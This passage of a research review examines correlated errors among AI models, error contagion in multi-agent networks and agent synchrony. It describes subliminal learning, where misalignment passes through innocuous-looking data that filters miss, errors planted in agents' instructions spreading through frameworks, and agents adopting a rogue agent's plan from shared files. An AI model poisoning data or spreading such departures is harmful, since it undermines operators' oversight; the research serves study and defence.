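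Tieman and Markou also used the scores to choose groups of models that vote. From the 501,942 possible groups of five among the 38 models, they took the 200 with the most diverse writing and compared them with other groups of similar accuracy. By majority vote, the diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions and the others gave 12.7. The diverse groups also gave slightly more correct answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6. But when at least four of the five models had to agree, the diverse groups declined to answer more questions than the others, and the answers they did give were right no more often.

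All five members of a diverse group were also wrong together slightly less often, on about 0.4 fewer questions per 100. Tieman and Markou suggest that there was little diversity to exploit, because the 38 models wrote similarly despite coming from 20 providers. They suspect that the models converged through similar training data and methods, and perhaps through training on one another's output.

### Programs that fail the same tests

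Engineers have long tried to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and combining the versions' outputs by vote. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this by having 27 programmers each write the same missile-interception program without communicating. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than would be expected by chance.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents running on 23 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini from as late as 2026. The agents wrote programs in Python, Rust or Pascal, and the 48 programs that passed an initial screening were run on a million random tests. Two or more programs failed the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they had failed independently.

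Most of the overlap came from one mistake in geometry. The task required the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is larger when the points form an obtuse triangle. Agents from several companies made this mistake, in all three languages.

Letting the programs vote in threes still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the 387 came from a single program that failed 10,469 tests, and two sound programs can outvote it. About a third of the trios failed at least one test. Those trios averaged roughly 416 failures and none had more than 419, so nearly all of them were probably failing the same tests. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made but not the one that many shared, just as averaging correlated errors cannot reduce them below a certain level.

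In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues ran a larger study, with twelve models and 224 programming problems. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests independently, they should both fail F₁F₂/T tests on average. For example, two programs that each fail three of ten tests would share 0.9 failures. In about two thirds of pairs, the overlap was significantly larger than expected by chance. It was larger still on extreme inputs, such as the largest number a program must accept.

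Combining five programs by majority vote raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When a single model wrote all five, voting achieved only 24% of the possible improvement, but reliability was higher, at 94%. This is probably because the strongest models wrote more of the programs that passed the initial screening, and their quality mattered more than the variety a mix of models would have offered.

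Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, which seems to contradict the two multiple-choice studies. They suggest that weaker models use the same generic solutions, while stronger ones avoid the simple errors those solutions produce. Repeated attempts by one strong model still tended to fail in the same places. A multiple-choice test also offers only a few wrong answers, and the best models may all choose the same plausible one. On present evidence, more capable models do not make more similar errors in every kind of task.

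### Whether several providers bring independence

An operator who worries about shared errors might use one company's model to check another's. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much this helps with 15 models from five families, which judged whether claims were true. A false claim slips through when both models accept it. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, this happens at a rate of

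p₁p₂ + ρ·√[p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)].

Gorbett and colleagues inferred each model's judgement both from its written answer and from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

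The formula shows why a lower correlation may achieve so little. Suppose two models from the same family each accept 20% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, they both accept about 9.8% of them. Replacing one with a model from another family lowers the correlation to 0.26, but if the replacement accepts 26% of false claims by itself, the joint rate is still about 9.8%. Joint rates for individual pairs in the study ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so choosing the right pair mattered far more than choosing different families.

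| Study | What it measured | Same source | Different sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues | Correlation between two models' errors | 0.36 (same family) | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | False claims that both models accept | 9.8% (same family) | 8.9% |
| Nogueira and colleagues | Share of the possible gain that five voting programs achieve | 24% (same model) | 44% |
| Ron and colleagues | Pairs of faulty programs that fail exactly the same tests | 65% (same coding tool) | 55% |

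Different sources did better in every row but were still far from independent. Larger panels have the same problem. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Kohli that nine leading models, acting as judges, provide only about two independent votes' worth of information. Under the formula for the effective number of independent deployments, this corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44.

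Some pairs of models are much less correlated than average. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models across 62 tasks. One group had an average correlation of 0.90, while Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.12 with each other and less than 0.20 with the group. An operator therefore has good reason to measure the overlap on its own tasks, since it is hard to predict from the providers' names.

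### Forecasts and trades based on shared information

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested three models that are now old, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that they work as "a single oracle with noise".

That figure is weaker evidence of shared bias than it looks, because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes and 0 for no), and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose two machines pick forecasts independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and half the questions turn out to be yes. The shared outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each machine's forecasts have a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/12), or 0.75. Real models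 forecast much better than that, so 0.75 is not the right baseline for them, but the example shows that a correlation near 0.77 can arise without any shared bias.

More tellingly, all three models overestimated the chance that the answer would be yes, by an average of 7, 12 and 14 percentage points, so averaging their forecasts would not have removed the bias. Spiro found no clear sign that human forecasters on Metaculus had adopted the models' errors after ChatGPT's release, but the test used only 179 questions and had a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated.

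In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the price's recent trend and volatility, and the views of analysts. A sensible trader buys when the price is below the true value and sells when it is above. Ross and colleagues used a regression to remove the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between price and value, then measured how similar the remaining parts were across models.

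The correlation rose with the models' general capability, and a shared provider did not predict it. With only 21 pairs, and each model in six of them, the study could easily have missed an effect of the provider. The models shared so much of their behaviour that the variance of their average remaining trade could not fall below about half that of a single model, however many of them took part.

The researchers then simulated a market in which agents running the same model traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The agents sent each other no messages, but they were coupled in a limited way because each could see the price that their combined orders moved. As agents replaced more of the random traders, the price followed the true value more closely. Similar behaviour helped here because the agents had sound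 information and all pushed the price in the right direction.

In another version, every agent received the same eight comments in each round, all claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. When models made up the whole market, the tracking error (the average gap between price and true value) reached five to seven times its baseline. Only 42% to 68% of orders, depending on the model, moved the price towards the true value, compared with all of them when the comments were neutral.

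The result shows that a single piece of bad information, acting as a common cause, can turn a helpful population of agents into a harmful one. It is weaker evidence about ordinary misleading news, because the comments also instructed the agents to trade on the lower estimate. Ross and colleagues ran each condition only three times. They used one model per market, so they did not test whether a mixture of models would have resisted better. They also did not give different false comments to different agents, which would have shown how much of the damage came from the comments being shared.

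### Traits that pass through training data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it, and called this subliminal learning. Their paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) describe the method and repeat part of it in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*.

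Cloud and colleagues found that a student model trained on a teacher model's filtered number sequences could acquire the teacher's preference for an animal and also its misalignment, a tendency to behave in harmful or unwanted ways. Tang and colleagues later adapted this method.

They also gave a mathematical reason to expect the effect when teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose that acquiring the trait moved the teacher's weights by a small amount d. This changes the teacher's outputs by about Jd, where the matrix J records how much each output responds to each weight. Training the student to imitate those outputs moves its weights in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between that direction and d is dᵀJᵀJd, which is the squared length of Jd and so can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any material, including number sequences, therefore either moves the student towards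 the teacher's weights along d or doesn't move it along d. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the guarantee no longer holds.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting points. Tang and colleagues later found some, but it was usually far weaker than between models that shared one. The risk is therefore greatest for deployments that descend from the same base model, as many do when companies adapt the same freely available model.

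Replications have found that the effect varies by model and by the preference being passed on. van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced it in Qwen, found it weaker in Gemma, and saw almost none in Ministral. Political preferences transferred more strongly than preferences for animals. One Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the comparison student. For a few animals the effect reversed, and students named their teacher's favourite less often.

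Filtering the data is unlikely to remove the trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to tell sequences by a teacher that preferred pandas from ordinary ones, but it did hardly better than guessing. Tang and colleagues found that the overall frequencies of the numbers accounted for 40% to 92% of the transfer in one family of small models, and 5% to 36% in another. A slight shift in frequencies may be invisible in any one sequence but still affect a student that trains on thousands. Students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), so a test for the original trait alone could miss the effect.

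Researchers disagree about the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of training that leaves the original weights unchanged and adjusts a small set of added ones. But Tang and colleagues observed the effect in a small model when they trained all its weights without LoRA, so LoRA can't be essential.

These experiments show how a hidden tendency can reach many models before anyone deploys them, but none measured whether students with the same teacher fail at the same time. For that to happen, the tendency would also have to cause harm, and the same circumstances would have to trigger it in many deployments at once.

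### From benchmark errors to failures in use

As with identical copies, errors that two models share on a benchmark make joint failures in use more likely only when both models receive the same input. If that happens in a tenth of trials, and in the rest their errors are independent and just as common, a benchmark correlation of 0.3 falls to 0.03 in use. The benchmark does not measure how often both models will receive the same input.

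The test format can also create agreement that has little to do with knowledge. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) examined the errors of 24 models for patterns that overall skill did not explain. The largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali reordered the options, the preference stayed with the letter, and it depended mostly on one small model. A tendency to pick "C" when unsure would raise agreement on a multiple-choice test but would not affect a customer-service agent that writes free text.

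A benchmark also leaves out other parts of a deployment that affect how alike models behave. Two different models may behave more alike in use than on a test because they look up facts in the same database, much as the agents in the trading simulation read the same comments. Different instructions from operators, or a person checking the work of only one copy, may make two copies of the same model behave less alike.

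In hiring, the same input does reach many deployments, because people send one résumé to several firms. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When the 20 firms used different models, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been weak enough that any sensible firm would reject them, so shared errors may account for only part of the difference.

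The harm also depended on how hiring worked. In another simulation, each firm could hire only one person. Applicants who found a job did best on average when every firm used the same model, because anyone wanted by one firm got offers from all of them and could choose. Firms were most likely to hire the best applicants when they used the newest models. Those models made more similar errors than a random selection of models did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

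Tieman and Markou point to a further gap between benchmarks and use. When agents work together, one model's output becomes another's input, so a bias they share could grow with each exchange. A test that puts each question to each model separately cannot detect this growth.

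## How errors pass between communicating AI agents

Agents that exchange messages can correct each other's mistakes or pass them on, which models tested separately cannot do. To study how errors spread, researchers vary which agents can send messages to which others and track a wrong claim from agent to agent. In most of these studies, the researchers plant the claim themselves, so they know where it started.

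### A threshold for the spread of a false claim

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, borrow a method from epidemiology to model one false claim in a network of agents. At any moment, each agent is in one of four states:

- Susceptible: neither the claim nor a correction is in the agent's current context.
- Exposed: the agent has received the claim but has not asserted it or passed it on.
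- Infectious: the agent asserts the claim, uses it or passes it on as true.
- Corrected: the agent rejects the claim and still has the evidence against it.

An exposed agent either adopts the claim and becomes infectious, or rejects it. An infectious agent may later accept a correction. If a corrected agent loses the evidence for the correction, for example because its memory is full, it becomes susceptible again. Researchers can identify all four states from message logs without guessing at the model's internal state.

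If the agents are alike and every link is equally strong, the early spread of the claim depends on the reproduction factor

R = q·τ·ρ(A).

Here q is the chance that an agent is open to the claim and, once exposed, adopts it, and τ is the average number of times an infectious agent exposes one neighbour before accepting a correction. A is a table with a 1 wherever one agent can send to another and a 0 elsewhere, and ρ(A) is its largest eigenvalue (unrelated to the correlation ρ). If every agent has k links, ρ(A) is k. R is the average number of agents that one infectious agent converts while the claim is still rare.

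When R is below 1, the claim dies out. One planted error leads on average to at most 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R) infectious agents in total, which is 2 when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. When R is above 1, the claim can spread to much of the network, although it may still die out early by chance. *Adjacency Spectral Radius Under Laplacian Sparsification* (2026) gives the equivalent rule for a standard epidemic model, whose threshold is one divided by the largest eigenvalue.

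Two networks with almost the same number of links can differ widely in their largest eigenvalue, ρ(A). If 32 agents form a ring, they have 32 links and ρ(A) is 2. If instead one agent is a hub linked to each of the other 31, they have 31 links and ρ(A) is √31, or about 5.6, which makes R nearly three times as large.

### Enough links for accuracy, few enough for containment

Agents also need links to reach accurate answers. In Niu and colleagues' benchmark, each agent has one opinion of its own and receives one from each neighbour. Every opinion is right with the same probability, independently of the others, and the agent adopts the majority opinion. More neighbours make the agent more accurate, so reaching a given accuracy requires a minimum number of links, k.

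Accuracy and containment can conflict. If every agent has at least k links, the average number of links is at least k. The largest eigenvalue is never smaller than that average, so R is at least qτk. Accuracy requires at least k links per agent, while containment requires fewer than 1/(qτ). If k is at least 1/(qτ), no network can achieve both. If k is smaller, a network in which every agent has exactly k links achieves both with the lowest possible R, provided that such a network exists.

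In Niu and colleagues' example, 32 agents are each right 65% of the time on their own. Each agent needs at least 16 links to be right 90% of the time. With τ = 0.12, the outcome depends on how readily agents adopt the claim.

| Susceptibility (q) | Links per agent at which R reaches 1 | Links per agent that give both accuracy and containment |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 50 | 16 to 31 (the maximum) |
| 1/3 | 25 | 16 to 24 |
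| 2/3 | 12.5 | None |

The safe range disappears once q reaches about 0.52. Above that, rearranging the links cannot help, so an operator would have to make agents more sceptical, correct them sooner or accept less accuracy.

In a network this small, outbreaks sometimes occur below the threshold and often fail to occur above it. Niu and colleagues ran 500 simulations for each setting and counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven agents became infectious. With q = 1/3, outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs with 16 links per agent, where R is 0.64, and in 19.6% with 30 links, where R is 1.2. With q = 2/3, the share of runs with outbreaks rose from 27% to 58% over the same range of links.

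The assumption of independent opinions is the weakest part of the example, because models trained on similar data share errors. If all 32 agents hold the same false belief on 15% of questions, no number of links can make them right more than 85% of the time, so they cannot reach the 90% target even when q is low. Additional links would still spread errors, even though the shared false beliefs remove much of the benefit of communication.

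### When each sender has a fixed budget

In the example above, an agent with 30 links exposes its neighbours nearly twice as much in total as an agent with 16. Suppose instead that each infectious agent has a fixed budget b of exposure, divided equally among its neighbours. With a budget of 1.8, each of six neighbours gets 0.3 and each of 30 neighbours gets 0.06. The total is 1.8 either way, so the agent converts the same number of others on average, and

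R = q·b

for every network in which each agent has someone to send to. In the matrix version of the argument, dividing each sender's column by its number of recipients makes every column add up to 1, and the largest eigenvalue of such a matrix is always 1.

The number of links therefore does not affect whether an error begins to multiply, but it can affect how far the error spreads. In Niu and colleagues' simulations with q = 2/3 and b = 1.8, R was always 1.2, but outbreaks occurred in 16% to 28% of runs, depending on the number of links.

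Real systems could follow either rule. Posting to a shared channel takes an agent the same work however many others read the post, so each additional reader adds exposure. An agent that hands each piece of work to one other agent is closer to the fixed budget. If each agent instead divides a fixed amount of attention equally among those who write to it, the rows of the matrix, rather than the columns, all have the same sum, and the number of links again doesn't affect the result. An experiment that adds links without controlling how much agents send or read can't separate the effect of the links from that of the extra traffic.

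### Six agents and a planted answer

Niu and colleagues tested the version without a fixed budget on six copies of xAI's model grok-4.3. They wrote 36 fictional tasks with two possible answers, planted a wrong answer in one agent, and let each agent write to two, four or all five of the others. They followed the error to its end in 12 tasks and for only one step in the other 24.

| Links per agent | Neighbours that adopted the error in the first step (average over 36 tasks) | Share of the other five agents that ever adopted it (12 tasks) |
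|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 1.333 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 1.667 | 0.333 |

First-step spread rose in exact proportion to the number of links, because a third of exposed neighbours adopted the error in every network. The design of the test almost guaranteed this. Each agent saw a reliability figure for its own private source, between 74% and 90%, and a figure of 80% for the false report. In all 420 decisions, the model followed the source with the higher figure, or answered that it was unsure when the figures were equal. Two of the six private sources were below 80%, so only a third of the agents could be persuaded. Final adoption stopped rising at 0.333 because four links were already enough for the error to reach every agent that could adopt it.

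The experiment confirms that more links expose more agents, but it can't show how readily grok-4.3 accepts errors when no reliability figures are shown. The sample is also small, with one model, six agents and only 12 complete cascades. Niu and colleagues did not measure how much the links improved accuracy in the same experiment, so the safe range of links remains a mathematical result.

### Hubs, chains and working frameworks

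Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted an error in six widely used frameworks for building teams of agents. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually relied on the notice, even in some teams with a reviewer agent. Where all agents shared one conversation, the error reached nearly all of them within three steps. In chains it spread one agent at a time, and in teams with a central manager it spread to all the workers once the manager had adopted it.

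Their model resembles Niu and colleagues'. If each infected neighbour has a chance β of persuading an agent in a given round, n infected neighbours succeed with probability

1 − (1 − β)ⁿ.

In networks where every agent writes to every other, the estimated probability that one infected neighbour persuades an agent (β) was 0.37, so two infected neighbours persuade an agent 60% of the time and five do so 90% of the time. Infected agents had a probability (δ) of only 0.025 of recovering in each round.

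An error grows at first if βρ(A) is greater than δ. Two agents that write to each other have ρ(A) = 1, so on these estimates βρ(A) is about fifteen times δ even in the smallest team. Halving the traffic would slow the error's spread but not contain it.

The eigenvalue rule fails for a strictly one-way chain. No message returns to an agent that has already passed it on, so ρ(A) is zero and, under the rule, no error can grow. Yet an error that starts at the top can still pass all the way down, and in the chain that Xie and colleagues fitted, it reached 92% of the agents. The rule suits networks with feedback, and Niu and colleagues assume that every link runs both ways in their result about the safe range of links.

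Where an error starts matters as much as the number of links. In two frameworks with a central manager, an error planted in the manager spread to every agent, while the same error planted in a worker spread to 10% or 16% of them. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in networks the agents had formed themselves. Errors from central agents spread faster and farther, while those from agents at the edge often stayed contained.

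In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) tracked unsupported claims through five rounds of discussion among six agents that answered 1,317 questions. The estimated reproduction number was 1.08 overall and 1.21 in networks with a few highly connected agents. Both are only slightly above the threshold of 1 and far below what Xie and colleagues' estimates imply. Six agents are barely enough to form a hub, so the difference between 1.08 and 1.21 is weak evidence about larger networks.

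The gap may arise partly because Xie and colleagues planted their error in an agent's own instructions, which it has good reason to trust. When they inserted a bare false claim through ordinary messages instead, it rarely corrupted the final product, except in one combination of framework and task, where it did so in 47% of runs. Claims that appeared to come from an authority corrupted the product much more often. Susceptibility therefore depends on how a claim arrives as well as on the model that receives it.

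Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct with time. Corrections at step 2 came after an average of 1.0 contaminated rounds of work, and corrections at step 6 came after 3.9. These figures show that later corrections leave more work to clean up, but they would rise even if agents accepted late corrections as readily as early ones, because more rounds have passed.

### Messages that correct and messages that mislead

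Experiments that plant an error can show how it spreads, but usually not whether communication improves the agents' answers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, instead gave agents ordinary test questions, with and without communication. They built 20 agents from four small models and five prompting styles, and measured how strongly pairs of agents tended to be right or wrong on the same questions.

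Without communication, the errors of two agents with different models and prompts had a correlation of about 0.35. The correlation rose by 0.18 when agents worked in a chain and each saw all the earlier answers, by 0.12 when they debated, and by 0.07 in a tree, where answers passed upward in stages. It rose by 0.01 when one agent acted as a hub and read everyone's answers while the others saw none. By the formula for averages of correlated errors, 20 agents are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones at a correlation of 0.35, and to 1.8 at 0.53, the correlation in a chain. Sharing a model added 0.10 to the correlation, but this estimate is less secure because leaving model sharing out of the regression barely changes the fit.

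The correlation between agents' failures can rise even when they fail together less often, because agents that become right together also raise it. Suppose debate reduces each agent's failure rate from 20% to 14% and raises the correlation from 0.35 to 0.47. The chance that both agents in a pair fail then falls from 9.6% to 7.6%.

Huang and colleagues also counted how many agents changed from right to wrong, and from wrong to right, between the run without communication and the run with it.

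| Questions | Arrangement | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Hub | 23% | 6% |
| | Debate | 26% | 11% |
| | Chain | 32% | 9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Hub | 6% | 25% |
| | Debate | 6% | 55% |
| | Chain | 6% | 55% |

The rows for the hub provide a baseline because every agent except the hub answered without seeing any messages, so most of those agents' changes must be chance variation between runs. Measured against that baseline, about 9% of the agents in the chain that had been right about misconceptions switched to wrong answers, and about 3% of those that had been wrong switched to right ones. In mathematics, about 30% of the agents that had been wrong switched to right answers, and almost none switched from right to wrong. An agent can check another's arithmetic, but when several models share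 a misconception, an agent probably takes their agreement as confirmation.

*Social Circuits Behind Multi-Agent Echo Chambers* (Meng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a task designed to produce that kind of false confirmation. One agent received evidence for the right answer, while all the others received the same misleading passage. With three agents, all running the small model Gemma-3-4B, a third round of discussion raised the share of wrong answers the agents corrected from 18% to 44%, but it also raised the share of right answers they abandoned from 1.5% to 21.5%.

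They then compared communication patterns using Qwen3-8B, probably on the same task. With three agents, full connection was the most accurate, at 73%, ahead of a star at 69% and a ring at 67%. With five agents, it was the least accurate, at 52%, compared with 57% for the star and 58% for the ring. If the task was the same, misinformed agents outnumbered well-informed ones by four to one in the larger group, instead of two to one. Full connection may have done worse there because it brought each agent more misleading messages. The same number of links might have helped if the additional agents had held good evidence.

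Other experiments by Meng and colleagues suggest that exposures do not all count equally. When an agent that had been right received seven messages in favour of a wrong answer, it switched in 6% of cases if the messages were copies of one another, 73% if they were rephrasings, and 95% if each offered different evidence. The formula 1 − (1 − β)ⁿ treats each infected neighbour as a separate attempt at persuasion, so it would greatly overstate the effect of agents that forward the same text. Bare answers also had much less influence than facts and reasoning.

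Since many messages help, removing links at random is risky. In *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) randomly cut between 5% and 80% of the links in networks that another program had designed for general-knowledge and programming tests. Most of the cuts lowered accuracy, though a few of the pruned networks matched or beat the original. Niu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shen and colleagues, which found that moderately sparse networks can suppress errors while preserving useful information. That study is the most direct experimental support so far for the idea that an intermediate number of links works best.

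### Errors in shared memory

An entry in a shared store can mislead any agent that later searches it, whereas a message reaches only its recipients. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents private memories, messages and a simulated web where they could publish articles. Some agents were told to promote one of 540 invented claims, and the rest, the honest agents, had to judge whether it was true. Across ten models, acceptance among the honest agents reached as high as 96%. The pattern of message links affected how fast the claims spread.

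When the promoters stopped, acceptance barely fell. Their articles remained searchable and kept exposing readers to the claims, which raises τ in the reproduction factor. The honest agents also remembered their earlier conclusions, which made them slow to recover.

Some of this acceptance came from a common cause rather than contagion, because every honest agent could find the promoters' articles from the start. Yu and colleagues note that when all the agents accepted a claim in the first round, the articles may have been the main reason. Acceptance also stayed high when the researchers prevented honest agents from publishing. Cutting the message links would probably not have stopped agents from accepting claims that they could all find by searching.

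*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes harmful behaviour in similar terms. One agent departs from its task, others find its plan in shared files, tool outputs or network services and continue it, and some of them recover. Even a very rare first departure can matter in a large fleet. If it happened once in 100,000 tasks, an operator running a million tasks a day would see ten a day, and the harm would depend mostly on how readily other agents adopted the plan and how soon they abandoned it. Wu and colleagues tested parts of this account separately and did not observe a self-sustaining outbreak. They also note that agents with unrelated tasks may share a network or storage that nobody intended as a channel.

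### How contagion differs from synchrony

An intermediate level of connection can also be best in ecology, but for different reasons. With too little dispersal, nothing refills an empty patch, and with too much, the populations may all be low when a shock arrives. In Niu and colleagues' model, agents with too few links are inaccurate because they receive too few independent opinions, and with too many links an error multiplies. Because these problems differ from the ecological ones, the 10% dispersal at which fruit fly numbers were steadiest does not indicate how many links agents should have. The ecological optimum also has some direct experimental support, whereas the range of 16 to 24 links was calculated from invented inputs.

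Contagion and synchrony also produce joint failure in different ways. In contagion, one agent's error causes the next agent's error. This requires a first error and agents that will adopt it, but the agents' states need not have fluctuated beforehand. In synchrony, movement between populations aligns their highs and lows, and a shared shock then hits all of them while they are weak. No population has to harm another. Agents might also synchronize without a planted error, but most of these experiments were not designed to detect that.

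The two mechanisms depend on different eigenvalues, so a change to a network can affect one without affecting the other. Suppose ten agents have a fixed message budget. R is qb whether they form a ring or all write to one another, and an error is equally likely to start multiplying. But λ is lower when they all write to one another, so synchrony develops faster. If the agents exchange a tenth of their state in each round, differences between them fade about six times as fast as on the ring.

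Limiting the links between agents may also work better against contagion than against synchrony. In Niu and colleagues' simulations with q = 1/3, cutting the links per agent from 30 to 16 reduced outbreaks from 19.6% of runs to 4.6%. In Fox and colleagues' bottles of predators and prey, halving the highest rate of exchange barely lowered the average correlation. These are different measures, and the large drop in outbreaks depends on R being close to 1. Xie and colleagues' estimates suggest an R far above 1, and in such a team a partial cut might reduce contagion as little as it reduced synchrony in the bottles.

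## Whether populations of AI agents synchronise

To test whether AI agents synchronise as natural populations do, researchers let agents influence one another for many rounds without deliberately introducing an error. The experiment closest to the ecological models is in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026).

### Agents on a circle

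Seventeen agents each have a position on a circle. At every step, each agent reads a description of where the others are relative to itself and chooses to advance, stay or move back. All the agents then move at once by the rule

new position = old position + ω + K·f,

where f is +1, 0 or −1 for the three choices. The agent's own speed, ω, lies between −0.05 and 0.05 radians per step (a full circle is about 6.28). The coupling strength, K, is the distance that a choice moves the agent. At K = 0 the choices have no effect, and the fastest and slowest agents drift 10 radians apart over the 100 steps of a run. The agents had no instruction to line up, and they could not see K, their own speed or any earlier step.

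Averaging arrows of length 1 drawn from the centre of the circle to each agent gives a measure of alignment. The length of the average, r, is 1 if all the agents are in the same place and 0 if they are evenly spread. Seventeen agents placed at random would have an r of about 0.2.

Some limits follow from K alone. If K is positive but below 0.05, the population can't stay together, because the slowest agent falls behind the fastest even if it always advances and the fastest always moves back. At K = 0.08, the slowest agent can keep up with the average if the share of steps on which it advances exceeds the share on which it moves back by 63 percentage points. At K = 0.15, a gap of 33 points is enough. Stronger coupling makes alignment easier to maintain if the agents choose to approach one another.

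Ezaki and colleagues described the same positions in three ways. One was a summary of six numbers that show whether the other agents form one, two or three groups. The other two were histograms of the share of agents in each of 24 bins around the circle, one with bins labelled by their centres and the other by their edges. The table shows how many of six runs ended with r at 0.9 or above.

| Description | GPT-5.4 mini, K = 0.08 | GPT-5.4 mini, K = 0.15 | Claude Haiku 4.5, K = 0.08 | Claude Haiku 4.5, K = 0.15 |
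|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical summary | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Histogram, bin centres | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Histogram, bin edges | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

GPT agents lined up only when they read summaries, while Claude agents at the stronger coupling lined up only when they read histograms. GPT agents that read bin edges often split into two groups on opposite sides of the circle.

Nobody could have predicted these outcomes from K, because at K = 0.15 the same agents under the same rule of motion aligned either in every run or in none, depending on how software described their surroundings. Unlike dispersal, the links between agents act only through the agents' choices, so an equivalent of the ecological conditions for synchrony would also have to include how a given model responds to a given description.

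The effect of weakening the coupling differed between combinations of model and description. Lowering the coupling strength K from 0.15 to 0.08 cut the number of aligned runs from six to two for Claude agents that read bin centres, but made no difference for GPT agents that read summaries.

The summaries also contain less information than the histograms, so the wording alone may not explain the reversal. In a separate test, Ezaki and colleagues froze 48 states and showed each to GPT in all three forms. The two histograms contain the same numbers, yet the probabilities of the three choices differed between them by 0.29 on average, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Repeats of the same description differed by 0.09. Ezaki and colleagues did not test whether a change of wording alone can align or scatter an interacting population.

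The agents had no goal, so their alignment was neither a success nor a failure. Generators on a power grid need to be synchronised, but synchrony would cause a queue if delivery agents all restocked at the same hour. The experiment was also small, with two models in the interacting populations and one set of speeds.

### Agreeing on a word

In the naming game, agents earn points for agreeing. Each turn has four steps:

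1. The simulation picks two linked agents.
2. Each proposes one of two words, based on its memory of its last five conversations.
3. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Both agents add the result to their memories and drop the oldest entry once the memory is full.

One word usually becomes dominant, even though no agent is rewarded for agreement across the whole population or sees anything beyond its own conversations.

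Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, ran the game with 1,000 to 100,000 agents. Querying a live model for every choice would have cost too much, so they used policies from an earlier study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026). An agent with two words and a five-conversation memory has only 1,365 possible memories. For each one, Flint, Aiello and colleagues recorded how likely a model was to propose each word. A simulated agent looks up the probabilities for its current memory and uses them to draw a word at random. The policies closely reproduced the behaviour of live models, but they come from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, which date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

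Passaro and colleagues compared four networks:

- a fully mixed population, in which any two agents can meet
- a network with hubs, in which half the agents have four or five links and a few have up to 100
- a more even network, with an average of 4.8 links
- a network in which every agent has exactly four links.

The four networks differ in which agents talk to each other, but each has the same number of conversations per round.

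For three of the four models, fully mixed populations agreed fastest and those with four links per agent agreed slowest. With QwQ, consensus was 1.3 to 12.2 times slower with four links than with full mixing, depending on the pair of words, and at most 1.8 times slower with 16 links. Llama showed no consistent pattern.

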